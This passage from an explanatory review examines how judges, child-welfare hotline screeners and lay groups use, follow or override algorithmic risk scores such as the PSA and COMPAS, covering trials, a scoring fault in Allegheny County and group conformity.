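Some of that noise had identifiable causes. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey about setting bail, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

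The study included only 62 judges, so the 10% who improved on the algorithm were about six people, and the evidence about how they did it is tentative. Still, the result makes a uniform rule on overrides hard to defend. Banning overrides would probably have reduced misconduct in this city overall, but it would also have stopped the few judges who did better than the algorithm. A court could not easily have identified those judges by seniority or by how rarely they overrode the score.

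### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Randomising which cases come with a score avoids relying on differences between judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge the PSA in a random half of first hearings after arrest. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. A local formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

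Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendation, which the researchers could calculate even when the judge did not see it.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
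| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so an agency can't measure a score's influence by counting how often judges follow it. The judge still overrode the recommendation often, choosing a signature bond in 48% of the cases where the judge saw a PSA recommendation of cash bail. The overall share of defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about a quarter.

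Ben-Michael and colleagues compared how many people in each group faced cash bail unnecessarily. Call *N* the number in each group who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. *N* is unknown, but the number who faced cash bail unnecessarily is *N* minus the recorded number who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups, so *N* cancels out when one group's unnecessary cash bail cases are subtracted from the other's. This gives the difference between the groups, but not the number of cases in either. The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told defendants their scores and they changed their behaviour.

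The difference was close to zero. Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the error rate for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. It also did not significantly change false positives or false negatives, and the analysis found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing when to override. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found tentative evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

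Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the PSA alone had determined the decisions. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but even that range showed that following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. They got a similar result for decisions generated by Llama 3, an open-source language model, from the same facts.

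This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas in Dane County the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Only a quarter of the defendants were arrested for a new crime, and 5% for a violent one, so most additional cash bail will count as an error however well the PSA ranks people. A more lenient threshold for recommending cash bail might have removed much of the judge's advantage.

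The comparison also depends on how much each kind of error matters. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were preferable to the PSA's if needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offender, so even someone who thought a missed offender was nearly three times as bad would prefer the judge. For missed court dates, needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below those ratios, they could not tell from the data which decisions were better.

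The trial has the strongest design in this research, but it covers one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding with and without the PSA. Another judge might have used the PSA better or relied on it more. The 1,891 cases were interim data, about 40% of those enrolled, and the researchers present their findings as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final results. A revised version of their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review still relies on the same 1,891 cases.

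### Avoiding blame

A score can also affect a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research, reports that Kentucky judges already saw risk scores when, in June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Researchers could therefore test this by separating the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

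Albright (2023) used this change to study bail decisions. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that judges who followed an official recommendation would bear less of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

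Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. Stevenson and Doleac interviewed judges there for their evaluation, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). Many of the judges said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

For sex offenders, Virginia used the score only to authorise longer sentences for those rated high-risk. Yet after the state introduced it, sex offenders as a whole became less likely to be incarcerated and received shorter sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack adverts in the 1980s.

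Elections can make judges override the algorithm less often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct rates changed little, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without making its use more effective.

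None of these studies observed a judge citing a score to justify a decision already made. The pattern of decisions is consistent with that, but it could have other causes. Asking judges may not settle the matter either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges said they considered many factors, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a later experiment, a rule that used only two factors best described how about three-quarters of the judges set bail.

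### Mistakes or other aims

Counting an override as a mistake assumes that the judge was trying to predict the same thing as the score. That assumption can be misleading, as in Virginia, where the state wanted to use a risk tool to identify low-risk people among those convicted of nonviolent felonies and divert them from jail or prison. Judges kept the final decision, and they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

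The score did influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation with those just above it, who were almost identical in risk. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the overall effect, they compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the state introduced the assessment. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges had shifted prison and jail time from people with low scores to people with high scores.

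Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that that shift reduced reoffending, as it should have if it had put more of the most dangerous people behind bars. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The researchers considered whether prison had cancelled the benefit by making high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, but incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

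Part of the explanation is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young offenders tend to score high, but courts have long treated them leniently because they see them as less culpable. After judges began using the tool, incarceration of young offenders rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison because it seems undeserved may have judged the risk correctly, but the decision counts as an error in the override calculation if the 19-year-old reoffends.

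In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They had earlier argued that the same reluctance probably affects bail decisions, and that previous research may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict.

This objection has less force against Angelova and colleagues' bail findings. The judges they studied may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Some may pursue other aims anyway, so the researchers repeated the analysis within groups of defendants who were similar in age, race, education or severity of charge. If the judges had done worse than the algorithm only because they favoured young people, most of the difference should have disappeared in a comparison of young people alone. The results were similar within these groups, and also when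 the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

Ashesh Rambachan, whose research Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, reanalysed the data from Kleinberg and colleagues with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a model where they made such mistakes would have improved decisions. Whether replacing them in every case would also have helped depends on the weight given to different outcomes.

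Legitimate aims do not explain every departure from a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because judges there treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Albright found that Kentucky's lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

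A defendant's wealth may also affect how judges use a score. In the earlier experiment with 340 judges, the risk assessment lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants and raised it for poorer ones, by about 15 percentage points in each case, according to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*.

### How much difference scores make

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the Dane County trial, which they call reasonably powered. They report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's own figures, 70% is how often judges' decisions agreed with the PSA when they had not seen it.

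Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the trial with a 2019 analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, who pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower after agencies introduced risk assessments (odds ratio 0.63). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but if 40% of people would otherwise have been incarcerated, it would lower the share to about 30%. The better reason for caution is that Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, so other reforms introduced at the same time might account for some of the fall.

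Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on scores, but they acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically, and their references do not include Albright's study of Kentucky. In that study, lenient decisions increased by 30% to 40% near a cut-off, which is a large response to advice that contained no new prediction. This does not prove over-reliance, since the advice may have been good, but it shows that such advice can strongly influence judges.

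Effects on individuals can also be large even when the average effect is small. Virginia's tool did not change the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders, but a one-point difference in score could shorten a person's sentence by almost a quarter.

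## Can child-abuse hotline staff tell when a score is wrong?

Researchers can rarely be sure that a judge has overridden a faulty score, because they can check the score only against what the defendant later did. They had a better test in Allegheny County, where a software fault meant that, until February 2019, the county's screening tool often displayed the wrong score for reports of suspected child maltreatment. Hotline staff didn't know about the fault, and researchers could later work out what the score should have been.

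### From a phone call to a decision

The county now hides the number when a score is very high, but staff saw it from 2016 to 2019, the years that researchers studied. In the process that Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) describe in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a screener took the call, looked up the children and adults in the county's records, and entered the details of the report before the software produced a score. The whole task, including a written report for the supervisor, took 25 to 35 minutes on average. People in Green and Chen's experiments did best when they formed a view before seeing the score. The county's screeners also had the chance to do this, but they did not have to record their view.

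At that time, the tool still gave each child two scores, one for placement outside the home and one for another call to the hotline, and it displayed the highest score of any child in the report. If the only child in a report scored 17 for placement and 15 for another call, the screener saw 17.

The screener then recommended one of three responses: screen the report out, send someone to find out whether it warranted an investigation, or screen it in. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software flagged the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, which only a supervisor could override. Even so, the county screened in just 63% of the 1,494 flagged reports in Cheng and Chouldechova's data. The flag depended on the placement score alone, so a report could score 20 for the risk of another call and not be flagged.

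Staff had no discretion over reports the county had to investigate, including allegations of sexual abuse or bodily injury. Researchers left these reports out, so their findings mostly concern suspected neglect and other problems short of abuse.

### The fault

The tool's queries to the county's databases sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so a family with several earlier investigations could appear to have none. Some scores also changed for ordinary reasons, such as investigators later identifying a different adult as the perpetrator.

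*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score that staff saw with the "assessed" score, which the same formula produced from corrected inputs. A longer version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, covers 10,946 reports. The score staff saw was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points, but they often changed whether the flag appeared.

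| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The flag was missing from 69% of the reports that should have had it, but it rarely appeared by mistake. The fault is therefore a good test of whether staff can cope with scores that are too low, but not of whether they can resist a false alarm.

### Scores that were too low

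Staff paid attention to the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the county introduced it, the share of reports that staff screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those whose assessed score called for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

But staff did not simply follow the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Among the screened-in families, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. When a report should have had a flag, staff screened it in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

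This is good evidence that staff did not rely on the score alone, but weaker evidence that anyone noticed an error. Suppose two reports both show a score of 13, but one should show an 18. The family that should have an 18 probably has a more worrying record, so a screener who read the record and never looked at the score would also be more likely to screen that family in, even though they had not detected the error.

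The errors were also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from the case data. A faulty query can only omit history that exists, so families with long records were probably more likely to get scores that were too low. Fogliato and colleagues also found that staff were more likely to screen in a report whose displayed score was too low than one with the same assessed score that was displayed correctly. If staff had only been correcting the error, they would have screened in both kinds of report at the same rate. The reports with scores that were too low may have contained signs of danger that were not reflected even in the correct score.

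Selective labels are a problem here too, because investigators' findings exist only for families whom staff screened in. Researchers can show that staff caught many cases whose scores were too low, but they can't count the children in danger whom staff screened out because of a low score.

### Scores that were too high

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high than with scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared similar reports with the same displayed score. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen a report in if its score was too low than if it was correct, but only 4 points less likely if its score was too high. Among reports without a flag, scores that were too high made no significant difference to whether staff screened the report in.

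Flags that should not have appeared are the hardest test, because staff needed a supervisor's approval to override them. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff screened in 57% of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, and take this as a sign that staff recognised some of the errors. But there were only about 40 wrongly flagged reports, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

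Fogliato and colleagues instead compared the wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Staff screened in the wrongly flagged reports more often, and investigators then found reason to act on them less often. The researchers see this as a hint of automation bias, although neither result was statistically significant by their standard. The two comparisons are compatible, because staff could have resisted some of the wrong flags and still given them too much weight.

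Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. Staff may also spot a score that is too low more easily, because a record of an earlier placement contradicts it. When a score is too high, the only evidence against it is the absence of such records.

Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern in a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. The study examined sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Which errors reviewers catch may therefore depend on their job.

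### New and experienced staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it might matter that many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting the records themselves. They asked whether people who had always worked with a score would be as good at telling when it was wrong.

Cheng and Chouldechova divided the county's 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven long-serving staff had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, and 16 newer staff had started afterwards and handled at least 300. They classed the other 49 as temporary. Each additional point on the score raised the chance of screening in a report by 0.8 percentage points for long-serving staff and 1.1 points for newer staff, other things being equal.

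This difference is small, and inexperience does not fully explain it. The temporary staff responded to the score about as much as the long-serving staff did, perhaps because the temporary staff used the tool too rarely to depend on it. Newer staff also screened in fewer reports than long-serving staff did when the reports had the same scores. Supervisors told the researchers they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which could explain part of that gap.

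Newer staff coped with the fault as well as long-serving staff did. Long-serving staff were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in an unflagged report when its score was too low than when it was correct. The difference was 15 points for newer staff and 14 for temporary staff. But the newer staff's office still employed people who knew how to screen reports without a score, and an agency that had lost all of them might get a different result. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of which children were maltreated, so they could not say whether following the score more closely made decisions better or worse.

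### Do staff offset racial disparities?

Fogliato and colleagues also compared the share of reports that staff screened in with the share that would have been screened in using the score alone. For the "score alone" column, they assumed the county would screen in the reports with the highest displayed scores until it reached the same total.

| | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
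|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before staff had the tool and while they used it, compared with 15 with the score alone. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that keeping people involved reduced disparities, but they found no sign that staff overrode the score more readily for one group than another. Staff seem to have kept the gap from growing by continuing to use information other than the score.

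In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) cite a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues as evidence that frontline staff may strategically soften a tool's recommendations. They also cite that study, and one by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, as stressing that staff need to keep the final say.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. Staff who decided every report by coin toss would eliminate the gap but miss many children in danger. The comparison with the score alone also uses the scores as displayed, and some of those were wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores were too high more often for white children than for Black children, so a working tool might have produced a gap wider than 15 points.

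The size of the gap also depends on what researchers hold constant. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, while the fault lasted, reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be screened in than reports about white children with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared once they accounted for which scores were wrong. Wrong scores can't be the whole explanation, because there was still a gap of 5.5 percentage points at the same score after the county fixed the fault. This gap shrank to 0.7 points when they also accounted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the children's ages, the allegations and the type of reporter.

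Cheng and Chouldechova conclude that race had no direct association with screening decisions. Fogliato and colleagues, who accounted for fewer details and compared Black children with all others, found that Black children were more likely to be screened in at every level of risk.

Controlling for more details does not necessarily make a measure fairer. If callers make more serious allegations about Black families than about white families for the same behaviour, an estimate that holds the allegations constant leaves out that bias, even though Black families still face more investigations because of it. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that the score has a similar problem because it draws on historical records that can reproduce racial bias.

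Researchers still disagree about whether the tool changed the racial gap. Haim and Vaithianathan report that another Allegheny County study, co-authored by Vaithianathan, found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals from home. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in screening.

### Beyond Allegheny County

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compared more than a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states, before and after agencies adopted predictive tools. These agencies used the tools during investigations instead of at the hotline. In 116 of the counties, the tool flagged children whose predicted chance of another confirmed finding of maltreatment within a year was above 50%. After a flag, the caseworker commonly reviewed the evidence in depth and a supervisor reviewed the file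 independently.

After the tools were adopted, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. Nationally, about one in five investigations confirms maltreatment. The share fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children, 0.8 for Black children and 0.5 for white children, and the decline was statistically significant for every group except white children. Eiermann takes this as a sign that the tools affected racial groups differently, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that the three effects differ.

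Among the tenth of children with the highest estimated risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child under investigation to come from a family on public assistance, so Eiermann concludes that the tools increased intervention in poor families. However, the results by risk level are hard to reconcile with the overall fall of 0.8 points. If the ten risk groups are equal in size, their effects average to a rise of about 0.3 points. The discrepancy may arise because Eiermann matched cases separately for each group, but it suggests that the estimates are sensitive to the method.

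The effects also varied between counties, and differences in population, poverty and workload did not explain why. Caseworkers may have used the scores differently from place to place. Eiermann could not check this because the tools' makers kept the scores private, so he had to estimate each child's risk himself. His study therefore shows how outcomes changed after counties adopted the tools, but not whether caseworkers recognised wrong scores.

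Haim and Vaithianathan's working paper studies a large county in the western United States where teams, rather than single screeners, decide which reports to investigate. From December 2021, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers found that access to the score had small effects that faded over time. They conclude that teams with access screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of those they did screen in to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation.

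The evidence for this is shaky. The abstract says low-risk screen-ins fell, but one passage in the results says they rose. The researchers also lacked precise records of which pre-tool meetings took place in the morning, so they could not properly check whether morning and afternoon teams already differed, as they may well have. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average risk score was the same. That difference is much larger than the effects the researchers attribute to the tool.

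The western county's working conditions help explain why findings from Allegheny County may not apply elsewhere. Its teams had an hour for up to four reports, about 15 minutes each, and were recorded as using the score for only 36% of the children. Allegheny's screeners spent about half an hour on each call and could open the correct records. Someone who had only the score, or no time to read the file, could not have compensated for the fault in the same way. Results can differ even within a state. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues in which predictive tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties, and disparities fell in others.

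### Wrong inputs and wrong predictions

In the Allegheny studies, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the formula would have produced with the right inputs. A screener can check for this kind of error because the records show whether there was an earlier placement. The tool did not display its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if it had. They also think staff might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped looking at the original records, which would have made the fault more harmful.

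Judging whether a correctly calculated score fits a family takes a different skill. Suppose a mother's long history of addiction gives her family a score of 19, but she has been sober for three years and the call is about a missed dental appointment. Every input may be accurate, but the screener can't look up whether 19 overstates the danger. The screener has to predict, and may never learn whether the prediction was right if the report is screened out.

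The scoring fault provides little evidence of whether staff can tell when a score is wrong, because the researchers used the correctly calculated score as their main standard. There is some discouraging evidence from the western county, where Haim and Vaithianathan report that the teams' decisions failed to predict which children would be removed from home within two years, and that selecting reports by score would have done better. But developers trained the model to predict removal, while the teams had to decide whether a report met the state's legal standard for an investigation. The model is also designed not to use the contents of the current report, so a team that screens in a child with a low score after a credible account of danger may be acting on information that the score lacks.

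## Does a group review a score better than one person?

A judge or screener working alone may miss an error that a colleague would notice, which is one reason agencies send difficult cases to teams and boards. In principle, a group can be right more often than any of its members, but that advantage shrinks when everyone in the group has seen the same score. Experiments with lay people suggest that groups follow a score more readily than individuals do, including when the score is wrong.

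### Why several reviewers might help

Suppose three reviewers are each right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning one person's error doesn't make the others more likely to err. All three are right in 27.5% of cases (0.65³), and exactly two are right in 44.4% (3 × 0.65² × 0.35). A majority vote is therefore right about 72% of the time with three reviewers, and 76% with five.

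Majority voting improves accuracy only if the reviewers do better than chance. If each of the three were right only 45% of the time, their majority would be right 43% of the time.

Pooling people's judgments improves accuracy only if their errors are independent, which is rare when they read the same file. Pooling the predictions of Dressel and Farid's volunteers raised accuracy from 62% to only 67%, when independent errors would have raised it to about 86%. The volunteers never spoke to each other, but they all read the same facts, so a defendant who defied expectations would have misled most of them.

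A shared score gives reviewers another source of shared error. Suppose the score is also right 65% of the time, and each of the three reviewers follows it in a random half of cases and judges the rest independently. Each reviewer is still right 65% of the time, but the majority is now right only 68% of the time, so the group has lost half its advantage over a single reviewer. The majority is right in 92% of the cases where the score is right, but in only 25% of the cases where it is wrong. A single reviewer would be right in 33% of the cases where the score is wrong, so the group is worse at catching the score's errors, which is what the agency convened it to do.

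### Groups and individuals with the same score

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals in an experiment on Mechanical Turk. The 326 participants read eight facts about each defendant from Broward County and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction based on the defendant's COMPAS score, with 5 or more out of 10 counting as yes.

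Everyone first practised alone on eight defendants and learned after each one what the defendant had gone on to do. COMPAS was right about five of the eight (62.5%), and participants were right 63.1% of the time on average. Everyone then judged six more defendants, 93 people alone and 233 in 92 groups. Each group started with three members, but 43 groups lost one. Members discussed each defendant in a text chatroom and had to agree on an answer before moving on. Each participant earned 40 cents for every correct answer.

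| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreement with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance (followed COMPAS when it was wrong) | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance (rejected COMPAS when it was right) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy gap between white and Black defendants | 14 points | 1.8 points |

The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant, but the differences in reliance were. Groups followed COMPAS's predictions more often, but were no better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones. Individuals followed COMPAS in 63% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 10 percentage points. For groups, the figures were 76% and 68%, a difference of 8 points.

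Groups followed wrong predictions 68% of the time, more than voting alone would explain. If three people who each followed a wrong prediction 53% of the time had voted without talking, their majority would have followed it about 54% of the time. The comparison is rough because many groups were pairs, but it suggests that the discussion, or the need for a unanimous answer, pushed people towards the score.

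When group members correctly overrode a wrong prediction, they rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Having colleagues who agree may make it easier to stand by an override, although groups overrode wrong predictions less often. Neither groups nor individuals understood the tool. Chiang and colleagues asked participants how much each fact influenced COMPAS, and the answers had almost no correlation with the facts' actual influence (0.10 for people in groups and 0.05 for individuals).

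The smaller racial gap in accuracy is the strongest result in favour of groups. Individuals predicted correctly for 48.4% of Black defendants and 62.4% of white defendants, while groups did so for 56.9% and 58.7%. Most of the narrowing came from better predictions about Black defendants, but some came from worse predictions about white defendants. Groups still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 12 points for groups and 19 for individuals, but this difference was not significant.

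The experiment had three main measures of fairness, and groups and individuals differed significantly on only one, the accuracy gap. The *p*-value was 0.028, which means that a difference at least this large would occur 2.8% of the time if groups and individuals were really alike. Chiang and colleagues did not adjust this figure for having tested three measures. A standard adjustment would triple it to 0.084, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The finding is promising, but another experiment needs to confirm it.

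At the end, participants learned what each defendant had done and divided the credit or blame between themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. Because group members also had teammates to share with, the researchers compared each share with an equal split. For correct decisions, individuals took 10% more than an equal share of the credit and gave COMPAS 11% less, while group members took 1% more and gave COMPAS 4% less. For wrong decisions, individuals and groups did not differ significantly in how they divided the blame.

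However, an equal share of the blame is a half for someone working alone with COMPAS and a third for a group member, whose teammates count as one party. A group member could therefore accept an equal share and still feel less responsible than someone who decided alone. These ratings also reflect how participants felt about a low-stakes task, not whom an institution would hold responsible.

### When heavier reliance pays off

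Whether a group gains from following the score more often depends on how good the score is. If the score is right in a share *a* of cases, the reviewers' accuracy is

*a* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − over-reliance).

Chiang and colleagues drew their cases from 30 defendants, and COMPAS was right about only 57% of them. In 1,000 such decisions, groups would follow 74 more correct predictions than individuals, but also about 65 more wrong ones. The net gain is about ten correct decisions, or one percentage point, which helps explain why groups were barely more accurate.

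If the score were right 80% of the time, the same habits would help much more. Groups would follow 104 more correct predictions than individuals and 30 more wrong ones, so groups would be right 67% of the time and individuals 60%. If the score were right less than about 54% of the time, groups would do worse than individuals.

These calculations assume that the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would stay the same whatever the score's accuracy. But participants would probably follow a score more if they had seen it perform well in practice. Even if the rates did stay the same, groups with the better score would be 13 points less accurate than someone who always followed it.

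### The score's authority in a discussion

The chat logs show several ways the COMPAS prediction influenced groups. It appeared at the top of each discussion as a message from a "risk analysis bot", and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members cited it to support an opinion they had formed from the defendant's record. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, then added that the machine agreed. Other members reposted the prediction so the group would not forget it.

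Groups could also use the prediction to break a tie. In one group, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then agreed to go along with the others. The group used the prediction to settle the case even though nobody had given a reason to believe it. A tiebreaker is especially useful when two people have to agree, because neither can outvote the other, and almost half of the groups had shrunk to two members.

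One person with a clear objection could lead a group to reject the machine's prediction. In another case, the first person to speak was unsure whether a defendant with one prior offence would reoffend, and noted that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member disagreed because the defendant had committed the earlier offence as a juvenile, and the others quickly accepted this. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups defer to the score when every member has a weak opinion, and reject it when one member is confident that it is wrong. The logs are consistent with this, but the researchers give examples rather than counts, and some groups never mentioned the prediction.

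Both discussions show how readily people adjust their judgment to match other people's, which psychologists call conformity. Conformity can be informational, when people assume others know better, or normative, when they want to be accepted or avoid conflict. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites Solomon Asch's experiment, in which participants answered an easy visual question after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the wrong answer in 37% of trials. Groupthink is a related failure in which a group settles on an answer too quickly because its members want to agree.

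A score can encourage both kinds of conformity. A reviewer may assume that a formula built from thousands of cases is more reliable than their own judgment, and two colleagues who disagree can accept the score so that neither has to give in to the other. Discussion could also weaken the score's influence if someone offers a different starting point. Chiang and colleagues note that groups might strengthen or weaken anchoring, but their experiment did not measure which happened.

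Groups may be less likely to settle on the score if their members think differently. Before the main experiment, participants had judged eight defendants without COMPAS, and the researchers used these answers to measure how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions. They classed a group as diverse if at least one of these factors influenced even its two most similar members in opposite directions. The 13 diverse groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, as did individuals, while the other 79 groups agreed with it 75% of the time.

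However, the diverse groups were not significantly more accurate. They also tended to rate the Black defendant as much less likely to reoffend when two profiles differed only by race, while the other groups treated the two about equally. Group size may explain part of the difference in reliance. A pair needs only one opposed relationship to count as diverse, while a group of three needs three such relationships, so the diverse groups were probably mostly pairs. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison.

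### What the experiment leaves out

Every group in the experiment saw the COMPAS prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the score took away an advantage that groups would otherwise have had. The cases also made a group advantage less likely. In a pilot study, people who judged the same 30 defendants alone and without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, and combining the votes of people who do worse than chance tends to make the result even less accurate.

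Everyone in a group also read the same profile. In a real meeting, one person may know the family, another may have read the medical records, and a third may remember how a similar case turned out. Pooling such knowledge is one of the main reasons to hold a meeting, but the groups in the experiment could not do this. The participants were anonymous lay people who discussed six defendants with strangers by typing, with no manager present and no prospect of working together again.

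Assignment to the two conditions was not fully random either. Chiang and colleagues moved 22 people from the group condition to the individual one because they had waited more than five minutes without finding partners, so almost a quarter of the people who worked alone had been meant for groups. The software also removed group members who were inactive for two minutes, which probably left the groups with more attentive people. The two sets of participants had performed about equally well in the practice round and relied on COMPAS to a similar extent, so a large bias is less likely but still possible.

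### Adding a devil's advocate

A traditional remedy for groupthink is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe it. This can improve a discussion, but people who argue against their own beliefs are less persuasive than real dissenters and may worry that the group will resent them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a large language model, a system trained to produce text.

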